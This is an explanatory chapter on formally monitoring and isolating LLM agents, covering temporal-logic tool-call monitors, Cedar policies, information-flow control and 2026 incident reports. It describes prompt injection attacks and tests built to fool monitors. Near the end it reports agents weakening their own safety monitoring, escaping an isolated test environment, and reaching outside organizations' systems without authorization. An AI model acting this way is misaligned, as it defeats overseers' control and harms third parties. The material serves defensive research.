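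AJPF cannot check a language-model agent the way it checks a BDI program, because a language model has no readable plans to explore. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned parameters, and its input can be any text, including emails and web pages that strangers wrote. However, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that the model's reasoning affects external systems only through tool calls. These calls form a trace that a monitor can check without knowing how the model chose them.

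### No refund before identity is verified

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service, and its policy forbids a refund before the agent has verified the customer's identity. With ◆p for "p was true at some earlier point", the policy is:

□∀c (refund(c) → ◆verified(c))

A monitor might check that whenever an agent refunds a customer c, it has already verified c. Without the variable, verifying one customer would allow the agent to refund any customer. Plain linear temporal logic (LTL) has no such variables, so many monitors for language-model agents use first-order temporal logic, which has them.

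An engineer then has to connect the formula to events. refund(c) is true when the agent proposes a refund to c, and verified(c) is true when the identity tool returns a match for c. A call to the identity tool is not enough to make verified(c) true, since the check may fail.

| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify(Ana)` returns "match" | `verify(Ana)` returns "no match" |
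| 2 | `get_orders(Ana)` returns one order | `get_orders(Ana)` returns one order |
| 3 | Agent proposes `refund(Ana, 40)`: allowed | Agent proposes `refund(Ana, 40)`: blocked |

The monitor blocks the call after the model writes it but before the refund tool runs, so no money moves. Blocking is enough to enforce this policy because only a refund can violate it. The monitor can also return the reason for the block to the agent. If the agent then verifies Ana successfully and proposes the refund again, the monitor allows it.

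*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes attempts from completed effects, which matters when an agent can try again after a blocked call. If the monitor adds the blocked refund to the trace as though it had happened, the trace violates the policy permanently, and the monitor may reject every later request. The monitor should instead compare each proposed call with the calls that took effect, and log failed attempts separately.

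Ferrando proves that the completed effects never violate a safety policy if four conditions hold: every effect passes through the monitor, the system handles calls one at a time, the monitor rejects every call that would break the policy, and a rejection always stops the call. Without the second condition, if a policy allows one refund per order and the agent proposes two at the same moment, the monitor could approve both because neither check might yet count the other refund.

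### Single calls and whole traces

In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. For the refund policy, the trigger would be a call to the refund tool, the condition would be that the customer is unverified, and the response would be to reject the call. Such rules are easy to read and suit policies that depend mostly on the current call.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many violations depend on a longer history. In one of its examples, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. It estimates the camera's motion, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and checks the format of the final result. The policy also requires the agent to check the motion estimate before using it, but the agent skips this step. Each call looks normal, and the final result passes its format check even though it may be wrong.

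VIGIL turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. A policy statement relates these events, for example by requiring the agent to validate a value before any step that uses it. A solver (a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true together) checks whether the recorded facts contradict each statement. If they do, the solver identifies the call responsible. VIGIL treats the record as complete, so any event missing from it counts as not having happened.

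Li and colleagues compared four systems on 152 recorded runs, mostly of office and engineering tasks. Progent converts a policy into a list of permitted tool calls. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read each run in full.

| System | Violating runs found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 compliant runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

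The gap between VIGIL and AgentSpec nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in emails and other tool results can misdirect an agent. VIGIL found 298 of 300 violations and AgentSpec found 290. Li and colleagues explain that a single call usually reveals the violation in this benchmark. VIGIL's advantage is therefore limited to policies that depend on earlier calls.

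The solver took 0.27 seconds per run on average. The full process took 4.38 seconds, mostly because a language model first had to translate the written policy. Developers could do this translation once and reuse it. Because the comparison used recordings, it does not show whether agents would have completed their tasks after being blocked.

### Checking the call while the model writes it

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, intervenes earlier. In its specification language, the main part of the refund policy would be:

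`Before(refund(customer=c1), True, verify(customer=c2), c1 == c2)`

Another condition can require that `verify` returned a match. If the refund call names an order instead of a customer, Agent-C can look up the order's owner in the shop's database. The trace may not contain this information.

When the model has written a complete call, a solver checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the specification. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model write another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can resume generation from the start of the tool's name. Commercial providers do not give users that much control, so Agent-C has to resubmit the whole prompt to their models. After a set number of failures, the agent receives an error message.

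Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The table shows results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 115 shop tasks, but the times are averaged over the shop and airline settings. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the written policy.

| Protection | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy | Time per task |
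|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 480 s |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 494 s |
| None | 38% | 26% | 333 s |

Agent-C's perfect compliance is expected, because the system blocks any call that breaks the specification. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, and suggests that a weaker model often finds a permitted way to do the task when Agent-C blocks its first attempt. On the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks than Agent-C (39% against 36%). Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. On the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from completing 77% to 80%, and GPT-5 from 71% to 74%. In 17 further shop tasks, the simulated customer asked for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the request in 29% of these tasks without protection and in none with Agent-C.

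Blocking unsafe actions does not always help an agent finish its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes another experiment on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and warn that the evidence comes from a single study. At the very least, the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how well a monitored agent works.

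### Contracts and unfinished obligations

Xiao and colleagues apply assume-guarantee contracts to agents in a system called ContrAgent. One of their contracts requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, the monitor rejects the call. A contract can also include an assumption about the environment, such as that the approval service supplies valid information. A report then shows whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

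Some policies require one action to follow another, such as a confirmation message after every refund. An ordinary LTL monitor would never reach a verdict on this rule, just as it wouldn't on a rule that every request must eventually get a reply. ContrAgent uses a version of LTL for finite traces, which gives a verdict when the session ends. Just before the session ends, the monitor reminds the agent of any unmet obligation. If the agent ignores the reminder, the monitor records a violation, but it cannot force the agent to send the message.

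The main test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, with 40 tasks in each. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and took about 2 seconds per task without any policy.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
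| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Both methods that relied on a language model to interpret the policy refused many permitted requests. Long policies made this worse. For procedures with ten or more constraints, the agent with the policy in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. SOPBench is a favourable setting for a formal monitor because its procedures already come as structured lists of conditions. Xiao and Liu are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose monitoring software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

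### Predicting a violation

ProbGuard estimates how likely a future violation is. According to Xiao and colleagues, it uses a learned model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when the estimated risk reaches a threshold. Dantas and colleagues group it with methods based on Markov chains and similar models, and it was the only system of this kind in their review.

For the refund policy, suppose that in past runs an agent that had opened an order for an unverified customer next verified the customer in 70% of cases, proposed a refund in 20%, and opened another order in 10%. Opening another order leaves the agent in the same situation, so the probability p of an eventual violation satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.1p, which gives p ≈ 22%. With a threshold of 20%, the monitor would intervene as soon as the agent opened the order. But in about 78% of such cases the agent would not have broken the policy,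 so most interventions would be unnecessary.

For a refund, waiting and blocking the call is simpler than predicting it. Prediction is more useful when blocking the last step would come too late, as with a car that has to start braking well before the obstacle. The estimates depend on past runs, so a new model or a new kind of customer could make them wrong.

### What the recordings contain

A short list of forbidden or suspicious calls is much easier to write than temporal-logic rules, and it may be enough to monitor an agent. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether temporal logic is needed by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 runs in which individually harmless calls combine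 to do harm.

They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one class of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device's settings.

| Recordings | Runs the rules flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo, ordinary runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

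Kekatos and colleagues consider the false alarm rate too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of ordinary runs, because the agent's job is to pay bills.

This is largely due to the recordings. AgentDojo's runs could not contain approvals, because the user sends only one message, at the start. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment. A list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts, so temporal logic added nothing at this stage. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 runs contain an approval before the harmful step.

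For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, where the policy requires the agent to ask for permission before changing anything. In 52.5% of these, the user gave permission before the change. The general rules would suit such recordings better, but τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would detect.

Formal monitoring did help where the recordings contained useful history. A more specific rule for banking allows a transfer only if the recipient p already appears in the account's records:

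□∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))

Compared with the general rule on payments, this rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 ordinary runs, but detection fell from 79% to 70%. Across recordings from all the available models, it removed 75 false alarms in 700 ordinary banking runs. It could not add any, because it flags only some of the transfers that the general rule flags. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15% to 11% and detection from 42.5% to 39%.

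Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer could write the same check in ordinary code. But a formula has an exact meaning, and several existing monitors can evaluate it. On STAC, for example, MonPoly, its formally verified version and an independent monitor, DejaVu, flagged the same number of runs. This is good evidence that the monitors evaluate the formula correctly, but not that the formula expresses the right policy.

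The payee rule also depends on where its information comes from. Outsiders can write some of the text an agent reads, so that text is not a reliable record of known payees. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the rule to accept only details returned by a lookup that the agent had requested. The new version withstood all four kinds of test designed to mislead the monitor, two of which had defeated the original in at least 94% of cases. The two versions gave identical results on the unaltered recordings, so an evaluation without such tests would not have shown the difference.

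Even mapping tool names to events can introduce errors. An early version of the monitor treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. This rule matched tools for inviting people to Slack, the messaging service, so the monitor mistakenly counted 595 calls as approvals. Correcting the matching rules raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40% to 64%.

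None of the recordings includes timestamps, so the researchers could test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they had written themselves. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, any approval, and the state before and after the action. The replays also cannot show how an agent would respond to being blocked, but in 52% of the successful attacks at least one rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, and in another 18% the alarm came at that call.

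ContrAgent's results on AgentDojo also depended on the information available to the monitor. In a replay of GPT-4o's runs, it reduced the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from 47.7% to 11.1%, blocked only one ordinary task that the agent would otherwise have completed, and took 0.16 milliseconds per call. However, its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's solution to each task. A company deploying an agent would have to get that information elsewhere.

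### Translating written policies into logic

Most organizations write their policies in ordinary language, and few employees can write temporal logic, so several of these systems use a language model to draft the formulas. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy and had it write a specification for Agent-C. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the generated specification gave exactly the same results as the handwritten one, with full compliance and 42% of tasks completed, though it contained some redundant checks. The test covered only ordinary shop tasks, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that matter in unusual cases.

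Dantas and colleagues cite less encouraging results from a benchmark in which language models translated task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. PDDL differs from the policy languages used here, but with those too, a monitor can perfectly enforce a grammatically correct formula that expresses the wrong rule.

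In Agent-C's language, one wrong operator can change the meaning of a rule. Besides `Before`, the language has `Seq`, which requires one call followed by another. A translator might easily choose `Seq` for "verify, then refund", but the resulting specification would require every session to include a refund. It would also accept a session in which the agent refunds an unverified customer, then verifies the customer and makes a second refund.

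VIGIL made a similar mistake with a calendar policy that restricted bulk changes. The language model left out the word "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. VIGIL rejects generated statements that refer to actions or values absent from the run, but this check cannot detect a statement that is merely too broad.

Xiao and colleagues limit such errors by having the language model fill in templates from a fixed list of conditions. Their system translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. It also checks whether the rules contradict each other, for example if one allows at most five calls to a tool and another requires more than seven. A reviewer can still overlook a missing word, and rules that pass the consistency check can still be wrong.

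Sometimes the written policy itself is at fault. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions that used published "skills", packages of instructions and tools for agents. It raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34 as violations. In one case, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on how often the agent could resubmit a failed job, so the agent kept requesting expensive computing time. In another, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a program was out of date, but the skills that used the program did not repeat the instruction, so a faithful translation of those skills alone would have omitted it.

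### Meaning that the events do not carry

Each of these monitors uses only part of the available information, and Ferrando gives an exact condition for when that part is enough. The policy must give the same answer for any two histories that the monitor cannot tell apart. Otherwise, no monitor with that information can always be right. Suppose a manager approves a report about incident A, and the agent then tries to send a report about incident B. If the events do not say which incident each belongs to, the monitor cannot tell this history from a legitimate one. In Ferrando's test, the monitor allowed this report when the incident's identifier was removed.

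Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, lets several monitors watch the same agent. They may use different formalisms, and each receives only the information it needs. The system translates their verdicts into a common form. In Ferrando's tests, it blocked a call if any required monitor rejected it. Ferrando tried this on a scripted agent that repairs faults in a computer system. A temporal monitor checked that approval and a backup were recent enough before a repair, and an ordinary program checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. Of six unsafe requests, each monitor alone let two through, but together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe ones. On a tool that did almost nothing, one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds per call and eight added about 0.9. Because the cases were constructed, they show that the monitors can work together but not how often a real agent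 would need them.

In one of the six cases, other software had wrongly labelled a report containing a secret key as harmless. The temporal monitor relied on the label and allowed the report. The second monitor caught the report by searching for a fixed string, but would have missed the same secret in different words.

Many harmful actions have no recognizable pattern of calls. Kekatos and colleagues also applied their five rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that includes privacy leaks and dangerous advice. The rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. On the same records, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe cases, and 97% of its alarms were correct. However, its rules came from R-Judge's description of the risks, so they fitted the benchmark closely. The cases it missed were again those that depended on meaning.

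Actions can also happen where the monitor receives no events. In one run that VIGIL missed, the agent called a script that created an archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required the agent to check the archive before deleting the original, but the archiving and deletion both happened inside the script, and the trace contained only the call that started it.

Conversely, a monitor can report violations that hardly matter. Xiao and colleagues took recordings from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, and checked them against 37 rules from its policies. In 97% to 99% of the runs where Claude 3.7 reached the correct result, it broke at least one rule, the one against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. The trace shows the violation, but someone who knows why the rule exists has to decide whether it did any harm.

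## Verifying the software around a language-model agent

A monitor can stop a forbidden refund only if every refund request passes through it and the agent cannot switch it off. Both conditions depend on ordinary software: the program that runs the agent's loop (the orchestrator), the gateway in front of the tools, the sandbox and the operating system. Engineers can read this code and sometimes prove that it is correct, which nobody can currently do for a language model. They can therefore assume that the model may output anything, and try to prove that the surrounding software still keeps the system safe. The AJPF proofs instead verified the decision-maker, using an unstructured abstraction of its environment.

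Prompt injection is a practical reason for this pessimistic assumption. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises designers to assume that a mistake or an attack can make an agent do anything it could do for its user. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also treats the model as untrusted and puts the controls at the tool call.

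### Reference monitors

Security engineers use the name reference monitor for a trusted component that checks every security-relevant action and stops those that break a policy. They have long set three requirements for it:

- It checks every relevant action, and there is no way around it.
- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small and simple enough for people to verify.

Li and colleagues describe VIGIL as a reference monitor, but they assume that it meets the first requirement instead of proving it. The second requirement also matters in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The third requirement rules out using a second language model as the reference monitor, although such a model can still serve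 as an extra filter.

### A proof for an email assistant

Suppose a company wants to prove that its email assistant never sends confidential text to an outside address. In a similar example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to know them.

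The software gives each email a label that lists its permitted readers, here {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}. Once the model has read both emails, anything it writes may draw on both, so only people who may read both may read the result:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in this set, so the software blocks the reply or asks Alex to approve it. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without Alex's approval.

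The general proof is an induction over the agent's steps:

1. Every email enters the system with a label that contains only people who may read it.
2. Every new text gets the intersection of the labels of everything that could have influenced it. Its label therefore contains only people who may read all of its sources.
3. The sending gate releases a text only if its label contains every recipient.

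The label on a confidential email never lists an outside address, so text derived from that email cannot go to one. The proof holds whatever the model writes, but it depends on assumptions about the rest of the system.

| Part | What engineers must verify | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The mail tool labels every email and attachment with the right readers | The mail server's lists of senders and recipients are accurate |
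| Data flow | The orchestrator combines labels correctly, and no file, log or stored memory loses its label | The operating system provides no hidden channel between programs |
| Sending gate | The gate checks the exact text and recipients, on every route out of the system | The mail server delivers the text to those recipients only |

The gate also has to handle addresses that stand for a group. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, its chat service, looks up the members of a channel and compares them with the label. But the policy also allows a message to unauthorized members if the model has read only trusted text. It guarantees only that untrusted text cannot cause a leak, so the model could still leak the sales figures by mistake.

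If a person can approve blocked messages, the theorem covers only messages sent without approval. The approval step is a weak point. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

### Model checking the workflow

A model checker can search a workflow for a sequence of steps that loses a label. It treats the language model as a nondeterministic component that may choose any available action at each step. For the email assistant, a small model of the workflow needs only three true-or-false facts: whether the current session contains confidential text, whether its label says so, and whether a notes file contains confidential text. It therefore has at most eight states.

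Suppose the programmer forgot to store labels with files. The checker would find this sequence:

| Action | Session contains confidential text | Label says confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Read an internal email | Yes | Yes |
| Save notes to a file | Yes | Yes |
| Start a new session | No | No |
| Read the notes | Yes | No |
| Send the notes to an outside address | Yes (violation) | No |

The gate works correctly, but it relies on a wrong label. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in FLOWSH, an experimental command shell for agents, by storing each file's label with the file. If the programmer makes the same change here, the label always matches the contents and the checker finds no violation. This holds for any language model, including one an attacker controls.

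The same assumption rules out most liveness results. A component that may output anything may never output anything useful, so one cannot prove that every email eventually gets an answer. Someone also has to write the model of the orchestrator by hand, whereas AJPF runs the agent's actual code.

Dantas and colleagues, who searched the literature in May 2026, describe model checking as the most common algorithmic basis for verifying agents' plans. But they conclude that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks.

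### Permission policies in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing rules about who may do what. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that each rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (a user or program) on a resource, and may add conditions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, so the order of the rules does not matter.

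AWS uses Cedar in a gateway that checks each call from an agent to a tool before the tool runs. The service became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). One sample rule permits a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited editions and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot change, but the model writes the order quantity itself. If the discount tool does not compare this number with the real order, the model could write 50 for an order of 5 and still satisfy the rule.

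Cedar has no loops or stored state, so a tool can translate its rules into formulas and analyze all possible requests at once. AWS gives several examples of what this analysis finds:

- A rule requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, so it never permits anything.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund for gold customers.
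- A rule excludes limited editions from a discount, and someone adds the condition that the quantity must exceed 200. The change looks stricter but actually permits more, such as a discount on 73 limited-edition items.

The lack of stored state also limits what Cedar can express. The refund policy from the previous section, for example, depends on an earlier identity check. Other software would have to record that check and supply the result with the refund request.

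Cedar's developers verify the meaning of policies in the proof assistant Lean, but the engine that makes the decisions is a separate program, written by hand in Rust. They check the engine against the Lean definition with differential random testing, which runs both on many random inputs and compares the answers. This testing could miss an error that appears only on rare inputs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes replacing the engine with machine-generated C code that has a machine-checked proof, but its policy language is less expressive than Cedar's. The paper concedes that both approaches change what must be trusted but don't remove the need for trust.

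Users of the AWS service can also write a policy in ordinary language and have a language model translate it into Cedar. The service checks that the result refers only to tools and parameters that exist, then analyzes it for logical errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar loop that starts from an agent's instructions and tool definitions. A wrong rule, such as a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, can still pass, as it can with ContrAgent's consistency check.

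### Information-flow control

A permission policy can check the recipient of an email, but not whether the text came from a confidential source. Information-flow control labels data with its permitted readers and usually also its integrity, meaning whether it comes from a trusted source. A typical integrity policy allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

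A simple version of this policy is very restrictive, because an agent that has read one untrusted email can no longer do anything important. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, reduces the problem by hiding untrusted data from the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

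1. FIDES stores the untrusted text of the emails in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names.
2. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers only whether there is a meeting request.
3. The main model sees this yes-or-no answer and decides whether to continue.
4. The second model extracts the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

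A malicious email can still produce a false answer or a false event, but it cannot give the main model new instructions. The policy has to accept one untrusted yes-or-no answer, on the grounds that so little information is unlikely to carry an attack.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a version that did not restrict the second model's answers. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

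| Setting | No protection | Labels and policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| **Average** | **84.3%** | **41.9%** | **50.0%** |

In separate tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none succeeded with the policy checks on. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

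FIDES lowered the average completion rate by 34 percentage points, but the policy checks caused only about 11 points of that drop. With the checks off, FIDES completed only 61% of tasks, mainly because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With the checks on, switching to o1, a stronger model, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

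CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter to track how values depend on one another (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). According to *SPA* (2026), each value in CaMeL carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. FIDES instead keeps one label for everything the main model has read.

FLOWSH extends information-flow control to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict because a command can download and run another program. It records which files and websites each command uses and combines their labels. It holds back file changes until the command finishes and the policy check passes. Network requests must be checked before they are sent because they cannot be undone.

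Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. Kim and colleagues also tested FLOWSH without human approval on 19 prompt injection cases, letting the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. No attack succeeded. This directly tested the assumption that the model may output anything, though on a small number of cases.

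The extra model calls also raise the cost of each task. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to web-browsing agents, estimates $0.37 to $1.42 per task with protection, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it.

These methods were still experimental in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework. In this version, data from any tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so a single omission can invalidate the guarantee without warning. FLOWSH handles missing information more cautiously. If its monitor fails to record a file access, FLOWSH treats the command as one that may have read any file.

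### Harm that the policy permits

Even a perfect gate enforces only its policy, and the policy may allow decisions that aren't sensible. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description. Costa and colleagues point out that this didn't violate the policy, because only trusted data had influenced the decision.

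Manipulated content can also pass through permitted actions. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of them may contain an instruction to write an empty summary. If the second model follows it, the agent sends the empty summary to the right person. A stricter policy could also require the content to be trusted, but that would prevent the agent from summarizing email from strangers.

Confidential information can leak without any confidential text leaving the system. Suppose an agent sends Marco a harmless message only if confidential figures show that sales have risen. Marco is allowed to read the message, but its arrival reveals that sales rose. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of confidential data but not leaks through the agent's choice of actions. They argue that preventing such leaks too would be impractical, because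 an agent that had read anything confidential could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

### Isolation and the 2026 incidents

A proof about a gate does not cover routes that bypass it. The AWS gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can also run programs on a machine with its own internet connection could bypass it. FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to the monitor. This sandbox relies on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to verify completely.

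seL4 is an operating-system kernel with only about 10,000 lines of C. Researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that its code matches a formal specification. They also proved that, in suitable configurations, programs can read or change each other's data only through permitted channels. A designer could run the agent in one compartment without a network connection and the gate in another. A verified hypervisor could separate whole virtual machines in the same way. These proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and they generally leave out leaks through timing. They also take the configuration as given. If an engineer connects the agent's compartment to the internet by mistake, even a perfect kernel will let the traffic through.

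In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during tests that asked them to break into fictional targets. The models could reach these systems because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the misconfiguration.

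In an assessment published in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended.

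"No internet access" was an assumption about the deployment, and stating it in the prompt did not enforce it. Like the assumptions in a robot's safety proof, it needed to be checked at runtime. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. For example, software could try to reach an outside address before each test and cancel the test if the connection succeeds. A separate network monitor could stop the test if any traffic leaves the environment, even by a path nobody thought to test.

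Such a monitor would not need information about the model's beliefs. This matters because one type of monitor that Anthropic later tested, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably detected the behaviour.

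OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure nine days before Anthropic's first report. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Verifying the isolation software could prevent this kind of escape if the vulnerability were in the code being verified. Verification would not have closed the connection that Anthropic and Irregular had left open.
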